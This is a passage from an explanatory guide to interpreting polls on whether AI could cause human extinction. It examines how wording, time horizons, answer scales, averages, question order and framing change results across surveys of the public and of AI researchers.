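YouGov's question is short, uses everyday words, and doesn't require people to estimate a probability. Its wording has stayed nearly the same since April 2023. If "concerned" exaggerates belief by the same amount every time, subtracting one result from another cancels the exaggeration. The result fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, according to the trade site MarketingProfs. That drop is too large to be sampling error and probably reflects a real change, even if neither number is a good estimate of how many people believe in the danger.

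This works only if people understand the question the same way each time. In a quiet year they may think mostly about how likely extinction is, but after a month of alarming headlines they may report how anxious they feel. Reported concern could then rise even if nobody thought extinction had become more likely. YouGov could check for this by also asking about likelihood each time, as it did in its second April 2023 poll.

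The polls also differ slightly. That second poll asked the concern question only of people who hadn't called extinction from AI impossible, and the 2026 version spells out "artificial intelligence". The share who weren't sure was 13% when YouGov (2023) first asked the question, 11% when YouGov (2023) repeated it that November, and 18% in April 2026. A change of a few points in concern may therefore mean only that more people said they weren't sure.

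The level of concern can also be informative for some purposes. In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, 80,000 Hours (2023), a nonprofit that gives career advice, suggested that if the 46% was taken at face value, people who warn about AI might worry less about sounding like science fiction. YouGov's finding that only 10% considered extinction from AI impossible supports this modest conclusion better than the 46% does. Neither figure supports the claim that half the public expects AI to end humanity.

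### Restating a headline

Readers can usually turn a headline into an accurate statement in five steps:

1. Find the question and its answers, preferably in the pollster's own questionnaire. If only news reports are available, treat their verbs as provisional.
2. Describe what people did in the terms of the answers they chose. If they said they were concerned, write "concerned", and avoid "believe", "expect" or "fear".
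3. Copy the claim with its verb and outcome intact, including any "could" or "potentially". Don't replace "threaten" with "destroy", or "civilization" with "the human race".
4. List the answers that the pollster added together, and give the strongest one separately.
5. Add who answered and when.

The technology site Futurism reported the Politico poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). The poll's question about destroying humanity measured how large people thought the risk was, and people can call a risk moderate without being terrified. An accurate version would be: "In September 2026, 63% of American adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who called it almost certain." Quinnipiac's own headline, "73% Concerned About Potential Threat To Human Survival", is much closer to accurate. It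 correctly says that people were concerned about a potential threat, and omits only that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

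## Checking the time horizon and the answer scale

A question's time horizon is the period it covers. Quinnipiac and YouGov gave no time horizon when they asked about AI ending humanity, and Monmouth said only "eventually", so respondents could each choose their own. Someone who expects the end within ten years and someone who can barely imagine it happening in the year 3000 may both say they are concerned.

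Rethink Priorities estimated from its April 2023 survey that 9% of American adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. YouGov asked that month without giving a time limit, and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. The figures rise with the length of time, as they would if people took the dates into account, but YouGov's may also be higher because "somewhat likely" sounds weaker than "moderately likely".

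YouGov's comparison is cleaner because it asked the same people about several periods in the same words. It asked how likely the human race was to end, from any cause, within 10, 100, 1,000 or a million years. Eighteen percent thought this at least somewhat likely within 10 years, and 51% within 1,000, so at least 33% of Americans gave a different answer for the longer period. Thirty percent of adults under 30 thought humanity likely to end within 10 years, compared with 13% of those 65 and over, but this gap narrowed over longer periods.

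Even people who have studied AI risk can seem to disagree much more or less depending on the period a question covers. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute. Karger's team brought together 22 people, some very worried about AI and some sceptical, who spent 50 to 100 hours on the question. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. For the next 1,000 years, the two groups' figures were 40% and 30%. The thousand-year question covered a broad set of outcomes, including the loss of half the world's population, so the longer period may not explain all of the convergence. Still, a poll asking about the risk by 2100 would have shown a wide gap between these people that an undated poll might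 have mostly missed.

### What coherent answers look like

A person's answers for different periods are coherent if the probability never falls as the period gets longer, because extinction within 10 years is also extinction within 50. Almost any pattern that meets this condition is possible. The table shows three invented respondents who all give extinction a 5% chance in the next 10 years.

| What the respondent believes | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
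|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is the same every year | 5% | 23% | 40% | 99% |
| Most of the danger comes in the next few decades | 5% | 12% | 13% | 13% |
| All of the danger comes in the next ten years | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The first row follows from multiplying the chances of survival. If humanity has a 95% chance of surviving each decade, its chance of surviving five decades is 0.95⁵, or 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of extinction. The second row might come from someone who thinks people will either lose control of AI fairly soon or learn to manage it permanently. The third row is also coherent, but a respondent who ignored the dates would give the same four answers.

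YouGov's respondents, who were more concerned about nuclear extinction than about extinction in general, also gave answers about likelihood that are hard to reconcile. Seventy percent thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to end humanity when the question gave no date, but only 51% thought extinction from any cause was likely within 1,000 years. At least 19% of the sample therefore said nuclear extinction was likely but did not say extinction was likely within 1,000 years. Their answers are consistent only if they expected nuclear weapons to end humanity more than 1,000 years from now, which few of them can have had in mind. More probably, naming a cause made extinction easier to imagine, or people without a date to consider were judging whether nuclear weapons could end humanity at all.

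Rethink Priorities and YouGov both asked each respondent about more than one time period. Someone who answers for 10 years and then sees the same question for 50 can tell that the pollster expects the period to matter, and may raise their answer for that reason. A pollster can test whether people notice the period without this hint by randomly showing half the sample only the 10-year question and the other half only the 50-year one.

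If Rethink Priorities had divided its 2,444 respondents this way and still found 9% and 22%, the 13-point gap would have been far larger than its margin of error, about 3 points before allowing for weighting. If both halves had given figures near 15%, respondents would probably have been answering a general question about whether AI is dangerous, and a headline about "the next 50 years" would have reported a forecast they hadn't made. A pollster can also keep the comparison within each person by asking half the sample about 10 years first and the other half about 50 years first, then using only the first answers for the test.

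### Likelihood in words

Pollsters who ask how likely extinction is also have to choose a scale. Most offer phrases such as "somewhat likely", which are easy to use but have no agreed numerical meaning. Rethink Priorities reports that an estimated 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely" in its April survey, apparently for the ten-year period. In June, when it asked for a percentage chance by 2100, only about 13% answered exactly zero. The longer period may explain part of the difference. But many people who choose "not at all likely" probably mean that the chance is too small to bother with, so it would be a mistake to report that two-thirds of the public ruled out extinction from AI.

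Some researchers attach numbers to the words, but the numbers differ between surveys. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report asking the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 to choose from seven ranges. They labelled 5–20% "unlikely" and 20–40% "possible but unlikely". In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, "unlikely" covered 10–40%. A person who thinks the chance is 7% would be in the "unlikely" range in the first survey and below it in the second.

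Ranges also hide differences at the bottom of the scale, where many answers about extinction belong. At the Harvard event, one option covered everything under 5%, so someone who thought extinction impossible had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 1 in 25. To calculate averages, Kestin and Soares counted everyone in this range as 2.5%. The average therefore could not have been below 2.5%, even if everyone in the audience had thought extinction impossible. This made little difference for an audience whose average was above 50%, but it could make a large difference in a poll of sceptics.

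### How one survey gives 26%, 15% and 1%

Percentages avoid the vagueness of words, but they are easy to summarise badly. The June 2023 survey by Rethink Priorities estimated the public's mean answer at 26% and its median at 15%, with a most common answer of about 1%. An invented group of 15 people shows how all three can be true at once. Suppose they give these percentages:

0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 15, 20, 30, 50, 50, 60, 75, 80

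The answers add up to 390, so the mean is 390/15, or 26%. The median is the eighth answer, 15%, because seven people gave less and seven gave more. The most common answer is 1%, and two of the 15 people, or 13%, said exactly zero.

Nobody in the group thinks the chance is about 26%, and nine of the 15 think it is lower. The five people who answered 50% or more, a third of the group, account for 315 of the 390 points, or four-fifths of the mean. If the person who said 80% had said 20%, the mean would have dropped to 22% while the median stayed at 15%. Large differences among very low answers barely change the mean. If the three people who said 1% really meant one in a million, it would fall only from 26% to 25.8%.

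The headline "Americans see a 26% chance of extinction" would therefore describe hardly anyone. The mean can be useful, for example to a forecaster who wants to pool many guesses and give the high ones their full weight. But a reader who wants to know what people believe needs to see how the answers are spread out. Rethink Priorities recommends publishing the whole distribution and warns that people who answer with a probability may not understand what it implies.

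Karger gives an example of this from a *New York Times* podcast, in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. As Karger recalls it, Khan said she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a low figure. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said maybe 15%. The public's median answer in June 2023 was also 15%, so some people who gave that answer may have meant it as reassurance.

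### Answers of 50% that mean "no idea"

People also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?*, a 1999 paper by the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, argued that many people who answer 50% to a question about probability are using the everyday phrase in this sense, rather than judging that something is as likely to happen as not. The survey records their answer as a number anyway.

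On most subjects this would pull the average towards the middle, but for extinction it makes people with no opinion look extremely worried. If 10% of a sample say 50% in this sense, they contribute 5 points to the mean (0.10 × 50). In the invented group of 15, leaving out the two people who said 50% would lower the mean from 26% to 22% and the median from 15% to 5%. The median drops so far partly because the group is tiny, but such answers can shift it in a large sample too.

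If the pollster publishes the full distribution, readers can check for a tall spike at 50%, with far fewer answers at 40% and 60%. A spike like this suggests that some people chose 50% because they had no real opinion. Readers can't tell which ones, because people also round to 50% when they have a real opinion close to it. The Harvard audience may have included both groups. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, labelled "roughly a coin flip", and only 17% of the audience were very or completely confident in their estimates.

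Some researchers explain the scale before asking their questions. The questionnaire for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, tells respondents that an event with a 50% chance is "equally likely as unlikely" to occur, and that 0% means it certainly won't. This should help people who have an opinion but are unsure how to express it. People with no opinion may still choose 50% unless they are offered a don't-know option.

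### From one in fifty to one in thirty million

Percentages are also a poor fit for rare events because the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, and people seldom use decimals unless encouraged to. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is possible but extremely unlikely has to choose between 0%, which sounds too certain, and 1%, which may be thousands of times too high.

Karger's team found out how much this can matter after a 2022 forecasting tournament, which *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes. The tournament asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events, to estimate and debate threats to humanity. The team also surveyed 912 college graduates online. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters'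 0.38% and the specialists' 3%.

The team then went back to the same pool of graduates and changed the question in two ways. It first showed them ten events with known odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. The median estimate for extinction from AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million. The new estimate is 600,000 times lower than the old one and 100 times lower than the odds listed for being killed by lightning.

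The examples may have produced the lower figure, rather than helping people express what they had meant all along. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the team later removed the lowest examples from the list, several people picked the lowest number still on it. They may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name", or they may have had no number in mind and borrowed one. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the odds format from the effect of the examples, because both changed together. A pollster could separate them with four random groups, two answering in percentages and two in odds, with one group of each kind seeing the examples.

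Examples can also push estimates up. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When Karger told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably killed more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Karger warns that this was a single case and that examples might not help on average. Researchers can test that for stings and lightning, because they know the true figures, but they can't do the same for extinction.

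Psychologists have long found that people overestimate small probabilities. In a 1948 experiment, even professors of mathematics and statistics did so. This gives some reason to suspect that 2% overstated what the graduates believed, but it doesn't show that 1 in 30 million is right.

The ratio of AI risk to total extinction risk barely changed between the two answer scales. In percentages, the graduates' median for extinction from AI (2%) was two-fifths of their median for extinction from any cause (5%). In odds, it was half (1 in 30 million compared with 1 in 15 million). Medians from different questions are an imperfect basis for such a ratio, but people seem to have had a fairly steady sense of AI's share of the total risk but almost no fixed idea of how large the total was. If so, polls can measure how the public ranks AI among other threats better than they can measure the probability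 it assigns to extinction.

Median estimates can differ widely even when surveys use the same answer format. Karger's survey of graduates and Rethink Priorities' survey both recruited through Prolific and asked for a percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but the graduates gave a median of 2% and Rethink Priorities' respondents gave a median of 15%. Rethink Priorities weighted its sample to represent all adults, so the higher figure partly reflects people without degrees. The graduates also had other threats to consider, which could have made the risk from AI seem smaller.

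### AI researchers' answers move too

If people's answers depended on wording only because they knew nothing about AI, specialists' answers should be much steadier. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* allows a comparison, using a survey of 2,778 researchers that Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts ran in late 2023. Besides one of the three randomly assigned questions about extinction or disempowerment, nearly everyone answered a question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For that question, they were to assume such AI would exist and divide 100% among possible outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

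| Outcome | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms human workers at everything | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

The first two rows compare researchers who were randomly assigned to questions with different time horizons, a comparison that polls of the public lack. The mean was 1.8 points lower when the period was limited to 100 years, which is within the margin of error for the difference (about 2.1 points). The researchers may have ignored the limit, or they may have thought that if AI doesn't destroy humanity in the next century it probably never will, like the respondent in the second row of the table of invented respondents. The survey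 data can't show which explanation is right.

Naming a mechanism had a clearer effect. The mean answer to the question about loss of control was 3.2 points higher than the mean for the general question, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. The median was twice as high, even though loss of control is only one way the same outcome could happen. The 2022 edition showed the same pattern, with medians of 5% for the general question and 10% for loss of control. Loss of control probably gave people something specific to picture, much as nuclear weapons did for YouGov's respondents.

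The question with the lowest mean should, if anything, have produced a high one, because respondents were told to assume very powerful AI and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. But the researchers answering it had to divide 100% among the outcomes, so they had to think about good futures as well as bad ones, and giving more to one outcome meant giving less to another. A public poll that asked only about extinction would not require respondents to do this.

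Wording had still larger effects on the researchers' forecasts of when AI would overtake people. Half of them estimated the probability that this would happen within given numbers of years, and the other half estimated how many years it would take to reach given probabilities. The first group expected a 50% chance after 34 years and the second after 17. The combined forecast for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116 when the question was about machines taking over every occupation instead of every task, even though an occupation consists almost entirely of tasks.

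### Whether the questions presume the threat

Critics thought the survey's wording caused bigger problems than a slight shift in the numbers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that such questions promote the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected especially to those that told people to assume AI would one day outperform humans at everything, because almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey didn't specify how extinction would come about, or what the AI would be capable of and when.

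Dietterich's point about assumptions applies only to some of the questions. The first three in the table didn't ask anyone to assume that such AI would exist, and anyone who thought the danger imaginary could enter zero. The question that did had the lowest mean, so the assumption probably didn't inflate the result. It is harder to dismiss the objection that asking for the probability of extinction suggests it is worth estimating, and that people may hesitate to answer a serious-looking question with zero. All four versions ask for a probability, so comparing them can't show how much this matters. Van Erven's complaint is fair, but adding a mechanism might well raise the estimates, as mentioning loss of control did.

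Grace replied in the same article that it matters whether most AI researchers take the danger seriously, and that at least one survey should ask them. In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) adds that about half of the participants answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction. She also stresses that the median was 5% or 10% in all four versions. This consistency is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular phrasing. It is weaker evidence that researchers really believe in a 5% chance, because every version asked for a percentage, and the change from percentages to odds, along with the examples, greatly shifted the graduates' answers.

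Grace also reports that researchers who had given the social effects of superhuman AI little or very little thought had the same median, 5%, as the whole sample. She argues that the result therefore didn't come from an excess of respondents who were already worried about AI, and this is good evidence for that. But researchers who had hardly considered the subject, including some who couldn't remember thinking about it at all, also gave the figure that newspapers reported as expert opinion. Five percent is a natural round number for "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, and that those who know least about them worry least. Specialists, too, can have nonattitudes on questions outside their specialty.

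If people's answers change with the wording, that therefore doesn't show that the public is unusually ignorant. Someone can know a great deal about AI and firmly believe that extinction is unlikely, yet have no number ready when a pollster asks for one. Pollsters also shouldn't treat the researchers' 5% as a fixed standard and call the public's 15% too high or its 1 in 30 million too low.

Nobody had tried the odds question on specialists or superforecasters when Karger spoke to Rodriguez in 2024. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected them to be less affected than the graduates, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Grace and colleagues similarly note that researchers who had thought more about AI's risks tended to give higher estimates, and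 infer that examples of rare events wouldn't reduce their answers drastically. That is plausible, but those researchers may have thought more about the danger because they already found it serious. Even a much smaller effect than the graduates showed would matter, since answers a thousand times lower would turn 5% into 1 in 20,000. Grace ran another edition of the survey in 2024, and wrote in October 2025 that its results were coming soon. She has kept the questions almost identical between editions, which helps track changes in opinion but leaves the effect of asking for odds untested.

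## Checking what comes before the question and beside it

People asked about AI and extinction have usually just answered other questions. They may also have read a paragraph about AI or rated nuclear war on the same scale. Two polls can ask the question in identical words and still get different answers because their respondents had different things in mind.

### Earlier questions

YouGov's first poll of April 2023 had three questions, the last of which was about the end of the human race. Respondents had just been asked how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a six-month pause in some AI development. The question about the pause quoted the open letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which could plausibly have increased concern.

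For its second poll, YouGov dropped the question about human intelligence and moved the pause question after the concern question. It first asked about the end of the human race from any cause, then about AI alongside eight other possible causes. Before asking about concern, it also asked how likely AI was to end humanity. The 10% who called this impossible skipped the concern question, so nobody had to accept the possibility just to answer.

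In both polls, 46% of respondents were concerned, and the share who were very concerned fell only from 19% to 18%. The second poll's margin of error is about 3 points, so the changes between the polls together probably shifted concern by only a few points. The 46% is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of the first questionnaire.

But YouGov changed everything at once, so the effects could have cancelled out. Removing the letter's warning might have lowered concern by 5 points, while a series of questions about the end of humanity raised it by 5. Only random assignment to different question orders could separate the two effects. Both polls also raised a grave subject before asking about extinction. A poll that began with AI's uses in medicine might have found less concern, and so might one that asked about extinction first.

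Question order may also have affected the best-known trend in these polls, the rise in worry that Monmouth reported, from 44% in 2015 to 55% in 2023. In 2023 its question about the threat to human existence came after a long series about AI. Six of those earlier questions have no 2015 results, so they were probably new. They covered ChatGPT, news articles written by AI (two questions), cheating at school, facial recognition and a federal regulator. So just before the question on human existence, many people had been thinking about new reasons to dislike AI. For example, 78% had said that news articles written by AI would be a bad thing.

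Before any of these six questions, Monmouth asked whether AI would do more good or harm, and the answers barely changed between the two years (42% expected more harm in 2015 and 41% in 2023). An order effect would produce this pattern, but so would a real increase in worry about human survival specifically. Some evidence also counts against an order effect. In 2023, people rated robotic nurses and AI safety systems at nuclear plants after the questions about ChatGPT, and the ratings were about the same as in 2015. If the new questions had turned people against AI in general, those ratings should have fallen too.

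### Introductory text

Pollsters often explain an unfamiliar subject before asking about it. In its second April 2023 poll, YouGov tested whether the explanation affected answers about the six-month pause by randomly giving people one of three versions. The table shows these alongside the first poll and a similar question from Rethink Priorities.

| Poll | Text before the question | Support | Oppose |
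|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, second poll | None | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, second poll | Technology leaders' warning | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, second poll | The warning and critics' reply | 60% | 20% |
| YouGov, first poll | Technology leaders' warning | 69% | 13% |
| Rethink Priorities | Views of "some" technology leaders and of others who disagreed | 51% | 25% |

YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. Only about 333 people saw each version, so the margin of error for the difference between any two versions is about 7.5 points. The warning might have made no difference, or it might have added as much as 11 points.

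The same warning got 69% support in the first poll and 61% in the second, a larger difference than any within the experiment. YouGov points out that the first poll took place shortly after the open letter came out. The samples and the preceding questions also differed. If thinking about extinction makes people want a pause, support should have been higher in the second poll, whose respondents had just considered nine ways humanity could end.

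Elsey and Moss suggest that Rethink Priorities found less support because its text was more neutral. It mentioned "some" technology leaders, while YouGov's mentioned more than 1,000. That may be part of the reason, but adding the critics' reply lowered support by only a point in YouGov's experiment. Rethink Priorities also recorded 20% of respondents as neutral. Among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause in its poll, compared with 72 to 76% in YouGov's three versions, so the remaining gap is fairly small.

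People can support a pause for many reasons, so these results may not apply to questions about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, provide the best test of how reading about AI beforehand affects people's answers. In 2024 they ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned some people to read five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

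The headlines about existential risk raised people's average rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. A pollster might report the share of people who gave a rating above some point on that scale. There are four possible cutoffs, and a rise of 0.28 in the average means that the increases in the share at all four add up to 28 percentage points. If the increases were equal, each would be 7 points. When Hoes and Gilardi used a scale from 1 to 10, the average rose by only 0.31, and the evidence for any effect was weak once they allowed for the number of hypotheses they had tested.

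Longer texts can change some opinions within an hour. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, and asked for their views before and after. Afterwards people thought AI's effect on society was worse and had less faith in safety testing. The results on society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't. But the evidence was too weak to tell if views had changed on whether humans might lose control of AI, the topic closest to extinction.

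An advocate's pilot study, *Effective AI Outreach*, reports a much more dramatic result, with 79% of participants saying that about three minutes of material had increased their concern about catastrophic risks. This is weak evidence because it relies on self-report, and someone who has just read a warning can easily guess which answer the person asking hopes to hear.

### Introductions in advocacy polls

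The AI Policy Institute describes its June 2026 questions as balanced, and most of the introductions in the full questionnaire (*AI Toplines*, 2026) do give arguments from both sides. Supporters of oversight warn of dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Critics reply that oversight would create red tape, slow innovation or give the government too much power. None of these critics says that the dangers are exaggerated, whereas the critics in YouGov's 2023 poll said that the open letter exaggerated them. A respondent relying on these introductions would conclude that everyone accepted the dangers and disagreed only about the drawbacks of oversight.

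Some of the questions have no opposing argument. In one, 84% agreed and 7% disagreed with the statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. In the published order, this question came after seven others about AI, two of which mentioned nuclear attacks. The statement also presents the risk as a fact and combines it with a demand on Congress, and the agree/disagree format invites acquiescence. Someone who thought the risk was small but wanted Congress to look into it would probably have agreed.

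The effect of the introductions is unknown because the AI Policy Institute published no version of these questions without them. Its report presents a test of framing, in which support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. But the questions describe different policies, from national-security testing to mandatory safety standards, so people may have been responding to the policies rather than the framing. The institute says it used split samples for some subjects, but the published results don't show separate sample sizes for these eight questions, so it is hard to tell what was randomized.

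Other pollsters deliberately brief people at length. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) tells respondents that its survey, which takes about 20 minutes, will give them background information and arguments for and against each policy. This is a sensible way to find out what people would want after some thought. It can't show what they believed before the briefing, so journalists shouldn't report the results as views the public already held.

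### How the poll describes AI

In January 2023, Monmouth found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Less than three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48% did. Monmouth had told people that AI was sometimes described as computers "being able to think for themselves". Elsey and Moss suggest that this may have made people imagine something hostile, but the two polls also differed in many other ways.

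| | Monmouth | Rethink Priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 26–30 January 2023 | 14 April 2023 |
| Sample | 805 people, selected at random | 2,444 people from an opt-in panel |
| Method | Telephone, with a live interviewer | Online |
| Description of AI | Included computers that think for themselves | Did not include this |
| Answers on good and harm | Three | More than three, with degrees of good and harm |
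| More good than harm | 9% | 48% |
| Equal good and harm | 46% | 19% |
| More harm than good | 41% | 31% |

Monmouth's question was also hypothetical. Monmouth asked what would happen "if computer scientists really were able to develop" computers with AI, which implies that AI doesn't exist yet. Its respondents may have pictured a future machine that could think for itself, while Rethink Priorities' respondents could have been thinking of ChatGPT.

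The difference in dates is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Monmouth got 11% with the same question in 2015, so the share expecting more good had barely changed in almost eight years. A jump to 48% in eleven weeks would have been extraordinary. Sampling error can't explain the gap either, since Monmouth's margin of error was 5.7 points.

The answer options probably explain some of the gap between the polls. The share expecting more harm differed by only 10 points, and most of the rest of the gap came from the middle answer. Someone who thinks AI will do slightly more good than harm may choose "about equal" when there are three options, but a mild version of "more good" when there are more. However, people who lean slightly towards harm should have left the middle too, and the share expecting more harm was lower in Rethink Priorities' poll, so the extra options can't easily account for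 the whole difference.

Even within one survey, the balance of opinion can reverse when questions ask about different kinds of good and harm. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that more Americans thought AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person (45.4%) than worse (34.9%), but more Americans expected harmful unintended outcomes (69.5%) than valuable ones (51.7%). The 48% is also not a reliable current figure, because the Quinnipiac University Poll reported in March 2026 that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good in AI's effect on their daily lives.

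In a survey before ChatGPT existed, the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI) randomly assigned people to be asked whether "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* reports no clear difference between the responses to the three versions. However, more than eight in ten people agreed with each version, so a frightening word could not have raised the figure much. People may also have pictured robots when they read "AI". When GovAI asked which technologies used AI, 64% chose social robots, but most people didn't think that Google Search or Netflix recommendations used it.

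The 2026 experiment by Hou and colleagues is more informative. Besides the group that read about catastrophes, 718 people read several pages about either language models or the systems that recommend videos and products. Half of the versions used human-like language. For example, one said that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the version without such language referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading.

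Human-like language made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including the risk of losing control of AI and AI's overall effect on society. The remaining result was inconclusive, as was the result on losing control for language models alone. The participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, and the experiment couldn't detect a gradual effect from years of reading such language.

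These results make it less likely that a few words about thinking computers could explain a 39-point gap. But Hou and colleagues changed only the style of each text, not its substance. "Computers that think for themselves" can sound like a different technology from a chatbot, and people may well expect it to have different effects. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, concludes that the role of these descriptions in shaping fears about the future still needs testing.

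### What AI is compared with

AI ranked fifth of nine causes for concern in YouGov's second poll, but last of the five specific causes in Rethink Priorities' poll.

| Cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned (YouGov) | Single most likely cause (Rethink Priorities) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 42% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 8% |
| Climate change | 52% | 27% |
| AI | 46% | 4% |
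| Asteroid impact | 37% | 9% |

YouGov's respondents could say they were concerned about every cause, whereas Rethink Priorities' respondents could pick only one. The drop from 46% to 4% for AI therefore doesn't show that the second group took it less seriously. The figure for pandemics dropped even further, from 53% to 8%, even though one had recently killed millions of people.

The pick-one question also asked about likelihood, and AI did worse on likelihood in YouGov's poll too. It ranked seventh of nine and, as in Rethink Priorities' poll, came below asteroids. So the two polls agree more than their headlines suggest, and both indicate that Americans in April 2023 considered several other threats more likely to end humanity.

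Asking about several threats side by side can also show whether a pattern is specific to AI. YouGov found that adults under 30 were much more concerned than older people about AI, but the age gap was about as large for asteroids, alien invasion and climate change. There was no such gap for nuclear weapons or world war. A special fear of AI therefore can't fully explain young people's answers. Young people may be more inclined to worry about a range of unusual dangers, or more willing to say they are concerned when a poll asks.

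Forced choices are common in message tests, which campaigns use to find out which arguments persuade people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The themes were children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst.

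Trippenbach and colleagues openly want to mobilise the public to demand regulation, and they believe the danger of extinction is real. They looked for the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative, and concluded that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. This aim differs from measuring belief, since a person can think extinction quite likely and still find a message about their children's safety more compelling.

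The scores are also relative, so some theme had to come last even if people found every message persuasive. With only three messages per theme, one bad message could lower a theme's average a lot. Without a single message about an AI therapist, the mental health theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people chose its other messages as best and worst about equally often. The ranking of existential risk also varied somewhat by age, and people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of the six themes.

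Message tests can mislead the public when their results are presented as ordinary polling. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, accuses Blue Rose Research of using leading questions in a poll about AI and jobs, and of measuring how well a false claim moved voters towards Democrats. Whether or not the accusation is fair, readers should check if a pollster was trying to find out what people thought or what would change their minds.

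The AI Policy Institute poll shows how much a result can depend on the alternative offered. When the choice was between no regulation and a temporary ban on building more powerful AI, 63% chose the ban. When the choice was between the same ban and mandatory safety measures, only 21% did. At least 42% of voters chose the ban in the first question but not in the second. These answers are consistent, because someone can prefer a ban to no rules and safety measures to a ban. But a campaigner could truthfully report either figure, and readers would get opposite impressions of how popular a ban was.

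### Extinction in general and from a named cause

In YouGov's second poll, fewer people were concerned about extinction in general (43%) than about extinction from AI. But 83% were at least somewhat concerned about extinction from one or more of the nine causes listed. So at least 40% of Americans said they were concerned about extinction from a particular cause after not saying they were concerned about extinction in general.

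YouGov attributes this to the conjunction fallacy and suggests that naming a cause makes people more likely to express concern. It is easier to picture how humanity could end after reading "nuclear weapons" than after reading only "the end of the human race". The general question also came first, before people had had much time to think of causes themselves. Because people use "concerned" loosely, some may also have been expressing dislike of the cause rather than worry that it would end the human race.

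A pollster could test the effect of order by asking a random half of the sample the general question after the list of causes. If people had just not thought of nuclear war, concern about extinction in general should rise to at least the 66% who were concerned about nuclear weapons. If it stayed near 43%, people would seem to be using "concerned" differently in the two kinds of question.

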